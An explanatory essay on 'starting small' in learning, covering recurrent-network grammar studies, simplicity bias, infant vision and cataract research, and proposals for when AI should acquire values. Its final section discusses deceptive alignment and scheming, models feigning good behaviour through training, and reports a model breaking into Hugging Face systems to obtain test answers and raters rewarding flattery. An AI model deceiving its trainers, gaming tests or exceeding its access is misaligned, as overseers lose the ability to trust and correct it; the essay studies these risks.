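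Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, again concluded that the networks needed neither simplified input nor limited memory. Both restrictions became a hindrance as the languages grew more English-like. Westermann (2000), in *Constructivist neural network models of cognitive development*, reports that they attributed Elman's result to his simulation settings. *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023) reports a related argument from Rohde and Plaut's work, that earlier studies may have stopped training the networks with full input too soon. The two explanations fit together, since a network that starts with tiny weights may take a long time to make visible progress.

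Stopping a comparison early can also favour the learner that gets the full input from the start. Bengio and colleagues trained a language model on text with only the most common words, then enlarged the vocabulary. A model trained on ordinary random input did better at first, but the staged model overtook it after enough training. A fair comparison therefore has to continue until both learners have stopped improving.

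Rohde and Plaut did not test limited memory directly in their 1997 paper. They mentioned preliminary results but did not report them. They argued that limited memory was unlikely to help because staged sentences had not helped and because, they said, Elman had found limited memory less effective than staged sentences. Elman's 1993 paper, however, describes the two results as equally good. The direct evidence against Elman's memory limit therefore comes from the 1999 simulations.

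Their 2003 chapter, *Less is Less in Language Acquisition*, extended the argument to people. Conway, Ellefson and Christiansen (2003), in *When Less is Less and When Less is More*, report that it disputes experiments that seemed to show a benefit of limited memory in adults. The chapter also cites evidence that adults speak to children in shorter and simpler sentences than to each other. If so, children may get a mild curriculum from their parents, but a benefit from simple speech would not show that a small memory helps. *More is more in language learning* (2019), a review of the human evidence, finds benefits from simpler speech early on but little or no evidence that limited capacity helps. It links greater capacity to better language learning.

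### How a network starts small without help

Before training, a simple recurrent network's memory, a copy of its previous hidden state, contains almost nothing useful, so the network can only learn from the current word. It might learn that a plural verb often follows "boys". To predict this, its hidden units must respond differently to singular and plural nouns, so at the next word the copied state carries a trace of the noun's number. The network can use this trace to predict words two places after the noun, and training then favors preserving the trace for longer.

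In this way, the useful memory grows one step at a time, much as it did when Elman lengthened the interval between erasures by hand. Rohde and Plaut corrected errors only through the current step, so their networks got no direct training in remembering over longer spans. They argued that simplified input can even do harm, because the network may develop representations that suit simple sentences and then have to reorganize them.

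Meaning helps this process. To predict "chase" in "dogs who chase cats bark", the network must use the fact that "dogs" is plural, so it benefits from keeping that information before it reaches "bark". If the relative clause must also describe something dogs do, its words carry further information about the noun. Weak connections between neighbouring words therefore help the network learn a stronger connection across the whole clause.

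The tendency is partly built into the network's design. *The language faculty that wasn't* reports that an analysis of the hidden units before and after training found a bias towards connections between nearby words. The network has to overcome that bias to handle clauses in the middle of a sentence, and it can do so only by training on sentences that contain them, which favours showing it those sentences early.

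Full input also gives the learner evidence about what the language does not allow. Gold's proof about learning from correct sentences alone assumes a speaker who will produce every sentence eventually but may withhold a whole construction for any length of time, so the learner can infer nothing from a construction's absence. Rohde (2004), in *Learnability, stochastic input, and connectionist networks*, replaces this speaker with one who uses each construction with some fixed probability. If a construction appears in one sentence in a thousand, the chance of missing it in 10,000 sentences is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A learner who hears that many sentences without it can reasonably conclude that it is ungrammatical or too rare to matter.

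A network uses this evidence automatically, because each wrong prediction produces an error. Staged input weakens the evidence, because relative clauses never occur during the simple phase and the network learns not to expect them. Rohde is also less worried than Elman about early mistakes. A network's categories are positions in a continuous space, so later training can separate two words that the network first treated alike. In a reply to the 1999 paper, Marcus (1999) questioned whether such networks remove the need for language-specific learning mechanisms.

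Westermann raises a different objection, that recurrent networks may already be "small" learners if they naturally begin with short patterns, which would make them poor models of an adult who takes in long stretches of speech whole. This defends Newport's account of why adults struggle. It gives little support for early limits in AI, because a network that already begins with short patterns has less to gain from a limit that makes it do so.

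### Simplicity bias in deep networks

The networks in this dispute were tiny, but gradient descent has a similar effect in larger ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out the mathematics for networks whose units only add and scale their inputs. In the simplest case, a signal passes through two weights in a row, and their product $a$ has to grow from a small value $a_0$ to the strength $s$ of the pattern in the data. If the two weights start equal,

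$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0},$$

where $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the network has learned half the pattern. Each weight's correction is proportional to the other weight, so growth is slow while both are small and then speeds up. With $a_0 = 0.001$, a pattern of strength 1 reaches the halfway point at time 3.5, and a pattern of strength 0.1 at time 23. The network learns strong patterns first although both are present from the beginning. With two starting weights of 0.001, $a_0$ is only a millionth, and the weaker pattern takes until time 58. That is one more reason to suspect Elman's tiny starting weights.

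In language, neighbouring words are usually more strongly linked than distant ones, so a model that learns the strongest links first will often learn short-range ones first. Real networks are more complicated than this model, but experiments have found a similar order. Kalimeris, Kaplun, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that a linear classifier, which weighs and adds up its inputs, could account for almost all of a deep network's early improvement. The network kept this simple solution as it went on to learn more complex ones. Belrose, Pope, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found that language models learn the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences before more complex regularities.

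If neural networks already learn examples in an order of their own, imposing another should achieve little. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) tested this on the image classifiers of the time. Different networks learned the images in a highly consistent order even without a curriculum. The paper then compared thousands of orderings in which the set of available images grew during training, with new images added from easy to hard, from hard to easy or at random. On standard image collections, easy-to-hard training had at most marginal benefits, and random order did as well or better, so any gain came from the growing set rather than the order of difficulty. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or many images had wrong labels.

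Simplicity bias can hurt the learner. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built data in which a simple feature and a complex one each predicted the answer. Networks could rely entirely on the simple feature and ignore the complex one, so they failed when the simple feature stopped being reliable. Full capacity from the start does not prevent this failure, because once the network has learned the simple feature, no error remains to push it towards the complex one.

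### Problems with no easy way in

The argument for full input assumes that learning easy patterns helps a network learn hard ones. Rohde and Plaut accept that some tasks have no easy patterns to start from. In a *latching* task, for example, the first symbol of a sequence determines the answer at the end, and everything in between is irrelevant. A network trained to remember over time has to pass the error signal back through every step. If 90% of the signal survives each step, only about half a percent remains after 50 steps. The irrelevant symbols contain no shorter pattern to learn first, so starting with short sequences may be necessary. Rohde and Plaut argue that language is different because the words in between usually carry related information.

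Parity is a harder challenge, because there is a mathematical proof that order can help. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of ones appears among five particular digits in a long string, and the network doesn't know which five. When zeros and ones are equally common, no single digit has any relation to the answer. When each digit is 1 with probability $p$, and $k$ digits matter, the difference that one relevant digit makes is

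$$\Pr(\text{odd}\mid 1)-\Pr(\text{odd}\mid 0)=(1-2p)^{k-1}.$$

For balanced strings, $p = 0.5$ and the difference is zero. If only a tenth of the digits are ones, the difference is $0.8^4$, or about 0.41. The answer is "odd" 70% of the time when a relevant digit is 1 and 30% of the time when it is 0, while an irrelevant digit has no effect. The network can therefore use strings with few ones to find the relevant digits, and then learn how to combine them.

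Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) gave a proof of this idea in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. Their data mixed sparse strings, which reveal the relevant digits, with ordinary ones. Under certain conditions, a two-layer network that trains on the sparse strings first can learn large parities in fewer steps than any fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, would need with unordered data. The unordered network has the same strings available, but the ordinary ones dilute the useful signal. This is stronger evidence for order than Rohde and Plaut's one exception, where the staged networks had seen extra sentences.

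The proof is consistent with the failure of staged training on XOR. Both digits matter in XOR, so the network doesn't need to find the relevant ones, and the trainer withholds the one case that separates XOR from OR. The proof also doesn't support limiting the learner. If a network could see only part of each balanced string, and one relevant digit was hidden, it could learn nothing about the answer from the remaining digits. The benefit comes from choosing the right strings, and the trainer needs to know which ones those are.

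Full input is therefore the better choice when ordinary data contain many easy examples and learning their patterns helps with the harder ones, as in Rohde and Plaut's English-like languages. A curriculum can help when such examples are missing or too rare, when training time is short, or when the data are noisy. To be useful, an early limit has to do more than make a network learn simple patterns first, because a network at full capacity already tends to do that. The limit is most likely to matter when the simplest pattern is the wrong one and the limit happens to hide it.

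## The case that weak infant senses shape later perception

Several years before Newport and Elman, the psychologists Gerald Turkewitz and Patricia Kenny argued for early limits on the senses. Their paper *Limitations on input as a basis for neural organization and perceptual development* (1982) rejected the conventional view that an infant's limits are handicaps to overcome. In mammals, touch and balance begin to work before hearing, and hearing before sight. Turkewitz and Kenny reasoned that developing senses compete in the growing brain. A sense that starts while the others supply little information can become organized before a more powerful one, such as sight, reaches full strength. On this view, a baby with an adult's eyesight might end up with poorer touch or hearing, or coordinate its senses badly.

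Similar reasoning applies within a single sense. A distant object casts a small image on the eye, and a newborn can't make out small images, so most of what it sees clearly is close by. Among nearby objects, a larger image usually means a larger object. The infant can learn this simple relation first and discover later that a distant truck can cast a smaller image than a nearby cup.

### What newborns see and hear

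Babies would rather look at a pattern than at plain grey. To measure their acuity, researchers show them a striped patch beside a grey one and narrow the stripes until the preference disappears. By this measure, Maurer and Lewis (2001), in *Visual acuity*, put a newborn's acuity at about 40 times worse than an adult's. The narrowest stripes a newborn responds to are 0.5 to 1 degree of visual angle wide, or roughly 3 to 5 millimetres at a distance of 30 centimetres. An adult can make out stripes less than a tenth of a millimetre wide at that distance.

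Much of the blur comes from the cones, the cells in the retina that detect colour and fine detail. Maurer and Lewis report in *Visual Systems* that the outer part of a cone in the central retina grows from about 3 micrometres at birth to 45 in adulthood. They cite an estimate that a newborn's central retina is 350 times less efficient at transmitting light than an adult's.

These limits ease at different rates. By six months, acuity is only eight times worse than an adult's, and it reaches the adult level between the ages of 4 and 6. Contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark, improves until about age 7. Colour vision develops sooner. According to The Hindu's *Brains that don't see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024), newborns see mostly in black and white, and their cones take about four months to mature. The cones keep growing for years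 after that.

Hearing begins before birth, when the womb lets through mainly low-frequency sounds. This limit ends abruptly at birth. In 2022, the laboratory of Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used computer models to test whether such a start could help. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, models that began with only low-frequency sounds did better on tasks that require listening over longer periods, such as recognizing emotions.

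### Faces after early cataracts

Researchers can't give a newborn sharp eyesight, but children born with cataracts provide a natural experiment. Some have lenses so cloudy that no pattern reaches the retina. A surgeon can replace the cloudy lens with an implant or a contact lens. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* explains that much of the retina's development continues despite the blindness. Children who have surgery years late therefore begin to see with better acuity than a newborn, and their colour vision is normal within days. If the early stage of coarse, colourless vision is useful, these children should lack whatever it provides.

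Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001), in *Early visual experience and face processing*, found a specific deficit in 14 patients who had been treated much earlier, after 62 to 187 days without patterned sight. The patients were 9 to 21 years old when tested, and each had at least nine years of visual experience. They saw two faces in succession and judged whether the faces were the same. The faces in one set differed only in the shape of the eyes and mouth, and those in the other only in the spacing of the features.

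| Upright faces that differ in | Patients | People of the same age with normal sight |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of features | 80% correct | 79% correct |
| Spacing of features | 62% correct | 81% correct |

When the faces were upside down, people with normal sight also did badly on spacing, scoring 59% where guessing would give 50%. The patients therefore judged upright faces about as well as other people judge inverted ones. Blurred vision during the test probably doesn't explain the patients' scores, because they were unrelated to acuity. The patients also did normally when they had to notice the position of a detail inside a geometric pattern.

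Le Grand and colleagues suggested that blur helps infants begin learning faces, because it hides most of the detail but leaves the outline and the positions of the features visible. The infant's brain would then develop around the spacing of the features, years before it becomes expert at recognizing faces. In 2018, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, attributed the patients' deficit to the sharpness of their first sight. Sinha's group also tested this idea in networks trained on blurred images.

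### Colour and greyscale pictures

The group made a similar argument about colour in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), a study led by Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang and Priti Gupta. It tested ten children who were born blind and gained sight late through Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India. Even months or years after surgery, they were markedly worse at recognizing objects such as a bus, a tree or a stack of books when the pictures had no colour. Children with normal sight showed no such drop. The group suggests that the late-treated children came to depend on colour because they had good colour vision from their first days of sight.

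The researchers then trained AlexNet, a standard image-recognition network, in four ways: on greyscale pictures only, on colour pictures only, on greyscale then colour, and on colour then greyscale. The network that moved from greyscale to colour recognized both kinds of picture well. The one that saw only colour did poorly on greyscale pictures and on pictures with altered hues. Reversing the order also gave worse results on greyscale pictures, even though that network had trained on them most recently. The researchers examined the networks and found that those starting with greyscale had learned to rely on brightness and barely changed their method when training switched to colour.

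This may answer Rohde and Plaut's argument that a learner at full capacity finds the easy patterns first anyway. If colour is the easy pattern, a network trained in full colour may learn to identify bananas by their yellow and neglect their shape. Starting with greyscale pictures removes that shortcut until the network has learned something more reliable. In later simulations, Vogelsang and colleagues found that networks trained only on greyscale pictures also recognized colour ones well, so the benefit may come mostly from the greyscale pictures themselves. None of the four training methods mixed greyscale and colour pictures throughout, which would have shown whether the greyscale had to come first.

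The evidence from the children is weaker than it first appears. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the same data and objected to the comparison of percentages. A rise from 50% to 55% correct removes a tenth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. They therefore measured each change in log-odds:

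$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the proportion of correct answers. On this scale, the first rise is worth 0.20 and the second 0.75. Some of the children with normal sight scored close to 100%, so a real benefit from colour could look tiny in percentage points. In the new analysis, the two groups depended on colour about equally. The data favoured a model with no difference between the groups by a factor of between 3 and 33, depending on the starting assumptions.

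Henrik Singmann, who reviewed Wallis and Martin's paper, reproduced their result but considered it inconclusive. The answer depends on whether one believes that people's abilities vary evenly in percentages or in log-odds, which is hard to establish. Practice could also have contributed, because the participants saw the greyscale pictures first, and those with low scores had more room to improve by the time they saw the colour ones.

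### Lost sight or a skipped stage

A larger problem for both the face study and the colour study is that the children missed all ordinary early vision, so their later difficulties could come from the blindness itself. The idea of a critical period suggests that some abilities may require sight in the first months, whether that sight is sharp or blurry.

The patients in the face study probably did not skip the coarse stage. Maurer and Lewis describe 12 infants who were treated between the ages of 1 week and 9 months. Within ten minutes of their first focused sight, their acuity was on average that of a newborn, however long they had waited. After an hour of seeing, it had reached the level of a normal six-week-old, and by their first birthday most of the treated eyes were in the normal range. The face patients started to see at similar ages, so they too probably began with coarse vision, though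 later than other infants and for a shorter time.

People treated years late start with sharper sight after surgery than a newborn has, but many of them could already see something before it. *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* tested 20 Ethiopian patients aged 8 to 20. Their acuity before surgery averaged 1.37 cycles per degree, where a cycle is one dark and one light stripe, compared with about 0.5 to 1 for a newborn. Many of these patients had therefore spent years with coarse vision rather than skipping it.

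Early blindness also causes damage that a skipped coarse stage does not predict. Maurer and Lewis tested 13 patients between the ages of 5 and 19 and found poor acuity in all 26 eyes. The patients typically needed stripes nearly three times as wide as others their age, even after only seven weeks of early blindness. In theory, a child who skipped the coarse stage should depend too much on fine detail, but these patients struggled to see it. In monkeys deprived of early sight, most cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to abnormally large regions of the scene, whereas the theory predicts abnormally small ones, as in networks trained on sharp pictures from the start.

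The theory's main attraction is that it explains many deficits with one cause. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that people who gained sight late have trouble with faces, with the overall motion of a pattern and with contours that the eye has to complete, all of which require combining information across a wide area. The paper acknowledges that critical periods could explain some of these difficulties. It also notes that early blindness harms the perception of rapid changes less than the perception of space, a finding that fits the theory poorly.

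Smith and Slone suggest that the missing experience was seeing faces. A child who gains sight later won't get the many close-up views of faces that a young infant gets, because by then the child and the parents behave differently. But studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces suggest that normal face perception requires early patterned vision, not early exposure to faces.

### Limits as by-products of growth

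Infant senses may be weak because they are unfinished. An infant's cones still have to grow to many times their length, and until they do, the infant cannot see sharply, whether or not blur is useful. Jinsi and colleagues, who favour a benefit from blur, also describe a proposal that extends the link between early birth and large brains. According to this proposal, helpless infants need more intelligent parents, so helplessness and intelligence may each have driven the evolution of the other. Poor eyesight could then be one of the drawbacks of a large brain.

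*From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition* proposes that the limits are more than biological constraints. In *Butterfly effects in perceptual development*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) call them causally responsible for later skills, which is a stronger claim than the cataract studies can support.

Infants' blurred vision could have begun as a by-product and still be useful now. But even if missing the blur harms children, that would not show that blur is useful to learners in general. Human brains have always developed with blurred infant vision and may depend on it for that reason alone. A brain that had evolved with sharp infant vision might do just as well. An artificial network has no such evolutionary history, so this kind of dependence would be no reason to blur its early training images.

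### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers can lift a limit early in animals without taking away any experience. Kenny (1984) did this with rat pups in *The Effects of Early Eyelid Opening on the Development of Intersensory Relationships*. The human equivalent would be to compare people who had the same amount of early sight but differed in how sharp it was.

*Motion perception* reports that as little as four to eight months of normal early vision is enough for children who then develop cataracts to perceive the overall motion of a pattern normally later on. Researchers had not run the same test with faces. Good results would show that the first months matter, but they could not separate the effect of seeing early from the effect of seeing coarsely, because vision in those months is both early and coarse.

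Researchers at Project Prakash came closer by dividing late-treated patients according to what they could see before surgery. Patients who had at least a newborn's acuity later improved at recognizing both faces and objects, while those who had seen less improved only at recognizing objects. The coarse-stage theory predicts this pattern. However, the groups were small, and a direct statistical test found no difference in the pattern between them. The patients with coarse sight had also been less completely blind, so the results do not separate the two explanations.

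A randomized trial after surgery could help distinguish between these explanations. Some patients would get the sharpest possible correction at once, and others would have their vision sharpened gradually. The National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 research, says the gradual approach might help. Both groups would have been blind for equally long, so better face recognition in the second group would be good evidence that a coarse start helps. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the period in which blur helps might already have passed. Gupta has suggested a similar approach for colour, in which children would spend a few hours at a time in a room without it. She told The Hindu that this raises ethical concerns and that researchers would first have to test it in animals.

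Premature babies might provide a better test, though only for hearing. Early birth doesn't give them sharper sight, since their visual acuity is about what their age since conception predicts. But it exposes them to unmuffled sound weeks sooner, without any period of deafness. The National Eye Institute suggests they might benefit from hearing muffled sounds for longer. If hospitals randomly chose which premature babies did so, researchers could later compare how well the children recognize emotion in voices, and early deafness could not explain a difference.

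## Four views on when an AI should acquire its values

In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) proposes that developers train AI agents (systems that act as well as answer) in stages of growing perception, reasoning and behaviour. At every stage, developers would teach the agents values at a level they can handle. He argues that people learn values this way from infancy, and that the early lessons continue to limit their choices as they become more capable. For example, parents teach a child not to hit people while the child is still too small to do much damage.

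This approach exposes a model to capabilities in stages and teaches it values along the way. Developers mostly work in the opposite order, and researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake. Some would teach values from the start of training, while others would wait until the model understands them. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested starting with the riskiest kind of training, while the system is weak. Others doubt that the order matters much.

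### Abilities a developer could hold back

A short context window would keep a young model from retaining information throughout a long task. Tools such as a web browser are easier to withhold because they are outside the network, and the developer can leave them unconnected. To hold back long-term planning, the developer would have to set only short tasks and reward only immediate results. The developer could also remove text about how companies train AI systems, so that the model learns little about its own situation. Only the short window and the missing tools are early limits in the strict sense.

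Planning and self-knowledge matter most for safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers AI systems that can plan far ahead particularly dangerous, because any plan to take control from humans would probably be complicated and take a long time. A model has what *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls *situational awareness* if it knows that it is a model in training, what the training will reward, and how the world works in general. Without this knowledge, it can't behave well just to get through training.

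The best argument for withholding these abilities starts from a dilemma in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20*. An unintelligent system may be unable to represent any value that humans care about, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist attempts to change its goals. Staged exposure could create a period when the model knows enough about the world to grasp these values but does not yet have the plans, tools or self-knowledge to resist them.

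A developer who delays a model's abilities could hope for two benefits. The first is a temporary reduction in risk, since a system without tools can do less harm while its values are unfinished. Gaining abilities later could also change which values the model settles on, and that difference could last after it has all its abilities. This second benefit requires path dependence, and it is the one in dispute.

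An AI may also develop abilities before the stage meant to introduce them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a general system may combine what it knows into skills that nobody trained. The paper proposes building AI without agency, which would withhold that ability permanently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) objects that agency may emerge in sufficiently capable systems anyway, and that a superintelligent chatbot could persuade people to give it more tools. Staged exposure has the same weakness, because a model trained on many documents about computers and people might work out what it is even if the developer has removed every document on AI training.

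Minai expects useful agents to keep learning throughout their lives, and he warns that this could gradually erase any "factory settings" for good behaviour. Early lessons would have to go deeper to survive. He hopes that staged teaching would embed values so deeply that an agent could not bear to violate them, but he supports this with a comparison to children and animals, not with an experiment. He expects only *bounded alignment*, meaning behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time.

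A related suggestion, circulated informally, is to enlarge the network and lengthen its context window during pretraining, and to start its social training before it reaches full size. This would be closer to Elman's staged memory than anything in Minai's paper.

### Values from the first token

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want developers to commit to a set of values before training begins and to build them into all of the training text. They regard the usual order, in which values come last, as a historical accident. Early models were so limited that developers worked only on making them more capable, and when the models became powerful, developers added value training to the end of the existing process. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace the idea of bringing up a machine to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed building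 a program like a child's mind and educating it.

Aydin and colleagues' main argument is that a model's skills and values would become entangled if it learned both from the same sentences, so it should be hard for anyone to remove the values and keep the skills. Ordinary pretraining mixes the voices of many authors, and a user can later prompt the model to imitate any of them. Aydin and colleagues would instead present all the text as the experience of one persistent "I". Along with the text of *Moby Dick*, the model would get a first-person account of somebody reading it. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land.

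Aydin and colleagues would also order the material. Lessons on honesty, for example, would start with simple definitions, go on to historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and end with hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. They acknowledge that the curriculum can't literally begin with values, because the model needs basic language ability first.

Another argument for starting early concerns lying. If human raters punish the lies they notice, a model that can already tell obvious lies from subtle ones can respond by switching to subtle ones. A model can't respond this way if it learns to avoid lying before it can make that distinction. A more practical argument is that thieves could steal a model's weights before the developer has done any value training, as *proposal align systems earlier in training* warns.

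The main objection is that a weak learner may adopt a crude substitute for the value. Early in training, a language model learns little more from a definition of honesty than which words often occur together. Somewhat later, it might learn the rule "do not say false things", which fits the simple examples but permits true statements chosen to mislead. Elman's XOR example illustrates the same danger.

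Aydin and colleagues reply, in effect, that children become decent without being able to recite the rules they follow, so a model could absorb values from the text without an exact definition. This addresses the worry that nobody can write values down precisely, but it doesn't show that a model that absorbs values early will absorb the right ones.

Drechsler and Plump would make some of the values explicit and have a separate program check them during training. Each value has a priority, and the program compares possible actions from the highest priority down. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying violates only truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks the lie higher but still records it as a violation of truthfulness. If two actions violate the same values, the program reports the case as undecided, and the developers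 can use it to improve the teaching.

This makes disagreements about values easier to inspect. But the program works from labels such as "manipulates a person", and something else has to decide whether a label fits a real conversation. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a wrong label leads to a formally correct but bad decision. If the young model supplies the labels, the program's decisions again depend on that model's crude understanding.

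Values acquired early could also become too hard to correct. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no fixed statement of human values can remain adequate as a system gains abilities and changes the world around it, so values need continual revision. Minai's stages allow for some revision, but nobody could correct a value that had become impossible to remove. This problem is more pressing with the method Aydin and colleagues suggest for producing the text, in which an existing model rewrites the training material for a new one. The existing model got its values from ordinary late training, which they argue is safe enough as long as no malicious user is trying to subvert the model. The new model would then hold those values more firmly, including any that the first model had learned slightly wrong.

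### Understanding before goals

In 2023, David Wheaton reached a nearly opposite conclusion about timing in his work on *deceptive alignment*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a deceptively aligned system as one that pursues a long-term goal its developers do not want, knows they do not want it, and deliberately takes power away from humans to achieve it. In Wheaton's version, the system cooperates during training so that it can pursue its own goal after it escapes oversight. He put the chance of this arising by default in transformative AI below 1%.

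Wheaton argued that a model needs four properties to deceive its trainers in this way. It must pursue goals, its goals must extend beyond the current training episode, it must understand what the trainers want, and it must have situational awareness. The result depends on the order they develop in. If the model understands the intended goal well before it acquires long-term goals of its own, he thinks training will make it pursue the intended goal.

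The trainers intend a goal $g^*$, the model understands that goal as $g$, and the model actually pursues a goal $h$. For example, the trainers may want a model that follows instructions within ethical limits, while the model has a slightly wrong idea of those limits. If $h = g$, the model pursues its best guess at what the trainers want. It can't be deceptive, because it doesn't know that $g$ and $g^*$ differ. When the mistake leads to a bad answer, training improves $g$, and $h$ improves with it.

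If the model instead wants to make as many paperclips as possible, $h$ and $g$ are separate. It can act on $g$ to score well and pursue $h$ later. Training then makes it better at knowing what the trainers want without changing its own goal.

Wheaton expects the harmless case because pretraining on a vast amount of text gives a model concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically before it has any real goals. Later training makes small changes to the weights, and a small change can more easily connect the model's behaviour to a concept it already has than build a rival goal. But the trainers need to include examples in which the intended goal and any stand-in for it lead to different behaviour.

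He argued that pretraining should not produce long-term goals by itself, because it scores each prediction separately and gives no credit for a worse prediction now that leads to a better one later. He also argued that deception should not emerge gradually. Situational awareness and long-term goals each help a deceiver only when combined with the other, so training would not strengthen either one first.

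That last step is weaker than it looks. If the benefit of deception is the product $ab$ of awareness $a$ and the reach of the model's goals $b$, then

$$\frac{\partial (ab)}{\partial a} = b,$$

which is zero only if $b$ is exactly zero. With a little of both, each strengthens the other, slowly and then quickly, like the two weights in Saxe and colleagues' model. Wheaton avoids this by assuming a threshold: a slightly longer-term goal brings no benefit from deception at all and distracts the model from the task, so training removes it. The argument depends on that threshold, and on trainers not rewarding long-term goals for other reasons. He expected that they would do so eventually, but only after training on shorter tasks.

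*Scheming AIs* allows for more possibilities. A model may acquire goals that reach beyond the episode as an accident of training, either before or after it becomes aware of its situation, and only then find a reason to deceive. Or training may create such goals because they lead the model to perform well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expresses the least certainty about the accidental route. In April 2025, it reported known cases of models learning the wrong goal from their training, but none in which that goal was long-term.

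Another objection is that even if Wheaton's whole argument is right, training may not reward the intended goal. Human raters have biases, and they sometimes reward flattery and punish unwelcome truths. A model that understands its training very well may learn that the goal that best predicts its rewards is "get high ratings", not "be honest". Wheaton leaves such models out of his estimate because a model that simply pursues reward isn't deceptively aligned in his sense. That is consistent, but it means that bad values could still be likely even if deceptive alignment is unlikely.

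Recent models have shown this kind of behaviour. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes an OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The problem was not that the model misunderstood what would earn a high score.

It is also unclear how good the early understanding has to be. A model might settle on a rough version of the goal and keep it even after learning a better one. Wheaton answers that $h$ refers to the model's current best understanding, much as a person who wants to be fair can change their mind about what fairness requires. If networks store goals this way, crude early values also threaten Aydin and colleagues' proposal less. Otherwise, both plans need the understanding to be nearly right from the start.

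If Wheaton is right, a developer who wants to use staged exposure should let the model read widely but withhold long-term tasks until the model has learned to follow the intended goal.

### Dangerous training first

Ngo suspected a trade-off between how safe a training regime is and how easily it leads to general intelligence. He described four regimes, listed here from the safest and hardest to the easiest and most dangerous. The last three use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to a reward.

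| Regime | What Ngo expected from it |
|---|---|
| Answering questions correctly | A system with no experience of acting and perhaps no goals, but also with concepts that have no grounding in experience |
| Limited tasks, such as games | Goals of limited scope, and skills that may not extend beyond the tasks |
| General tasks in large simulations over long periods | Broad skills, along with rewards for pursuing large-scale goals |
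| Competition against other agents | Faster growth of intelligence, but possibly also deception, manipulation and aggression |

Ngo proposed going through the table from the bottom up. An agent would begin in competition, move to general simulated tasks once it reached a certain level, then to limited tasks, and finally to answering questions. Ngo would give a system the most freedom early, while it is too weak to misuse that freedom, and narrow its training later, whereas a conventional staged plan gives a system more freedom as it grows.

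The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the safer regimes are mainly hard to *start* in, so an agent that is already fairly intelligent could keep improving in them at nearly the same rate. Ngo gave some reasons for this. Trainers can make questions almost arbitrarily difficult, so a capable agent won't run out of challenges. Such an agent also explores better than a beginner and can learn from rarer rewards. And if it has acted in a world, it can connect words to things.

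He compared the plan to the education of Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before age two and still earned a degree in four years. He suggested that evolution had already prepared her brain, so she could learn from much poorer input than a brain starting from nothing would need. He stressed that this was speculative.

The second hypothesis is that the agent does not keep the dangerous traits it learned earlier. This is the plan's weakest point, and Ngo was very uncertain about it. An agent that has learned to win by misleading its rivals might keep doing so until its training actively discourages it, and training on factual questions may never do that. He suggested that developers find the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals, remove them at the transition and let the agent develop new ones under safer training. This works only if developers can separate those parts from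 the ones that hold knowledge and skill, which he proposed testing in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Answering questions is not necessarily safe either. A system that gives directions to a bank must be able to plan a route, and one that writes good advertising slogans needs a model of what persuades people. A very capable question-answerer may therefore contain much of what makes an agent dangerous, even if its recent training consisted only of answering questions.

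The first hypothesis is also weaker now, because developers have since built highly capable general systems by starting with text prediction and adding reinforcement learning on longer tasks afterwards. This order roughly follows Ngo's table from top to bottom. Since starting at the safe end worked, developers have less reason to accept the risks of starting in competition. The plan might still make sense for robots or other systems that have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, which is also where Wheaton thought his own argument might fail.

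### Late training, and training that builds abilities

A fourth group of arguments gives less weight to order. In one version, a model's values come mainly from whichever part of training produces its abilities. Almost any model can learn to say that it is a friendly chatbot that would never harm anyone, but it may learn only to say so when asked. A religious upbringing often has a large effect on how people live, while a single ethics class usually has little. On this account, the upbringing matters more partly because it takes up more of the child's time, but mainly because the child learns how to get things done within it. By the same reasoning, the habits that guide a model through a month-long project will come from training on long projects, whether the developer teaches ethics before or after.

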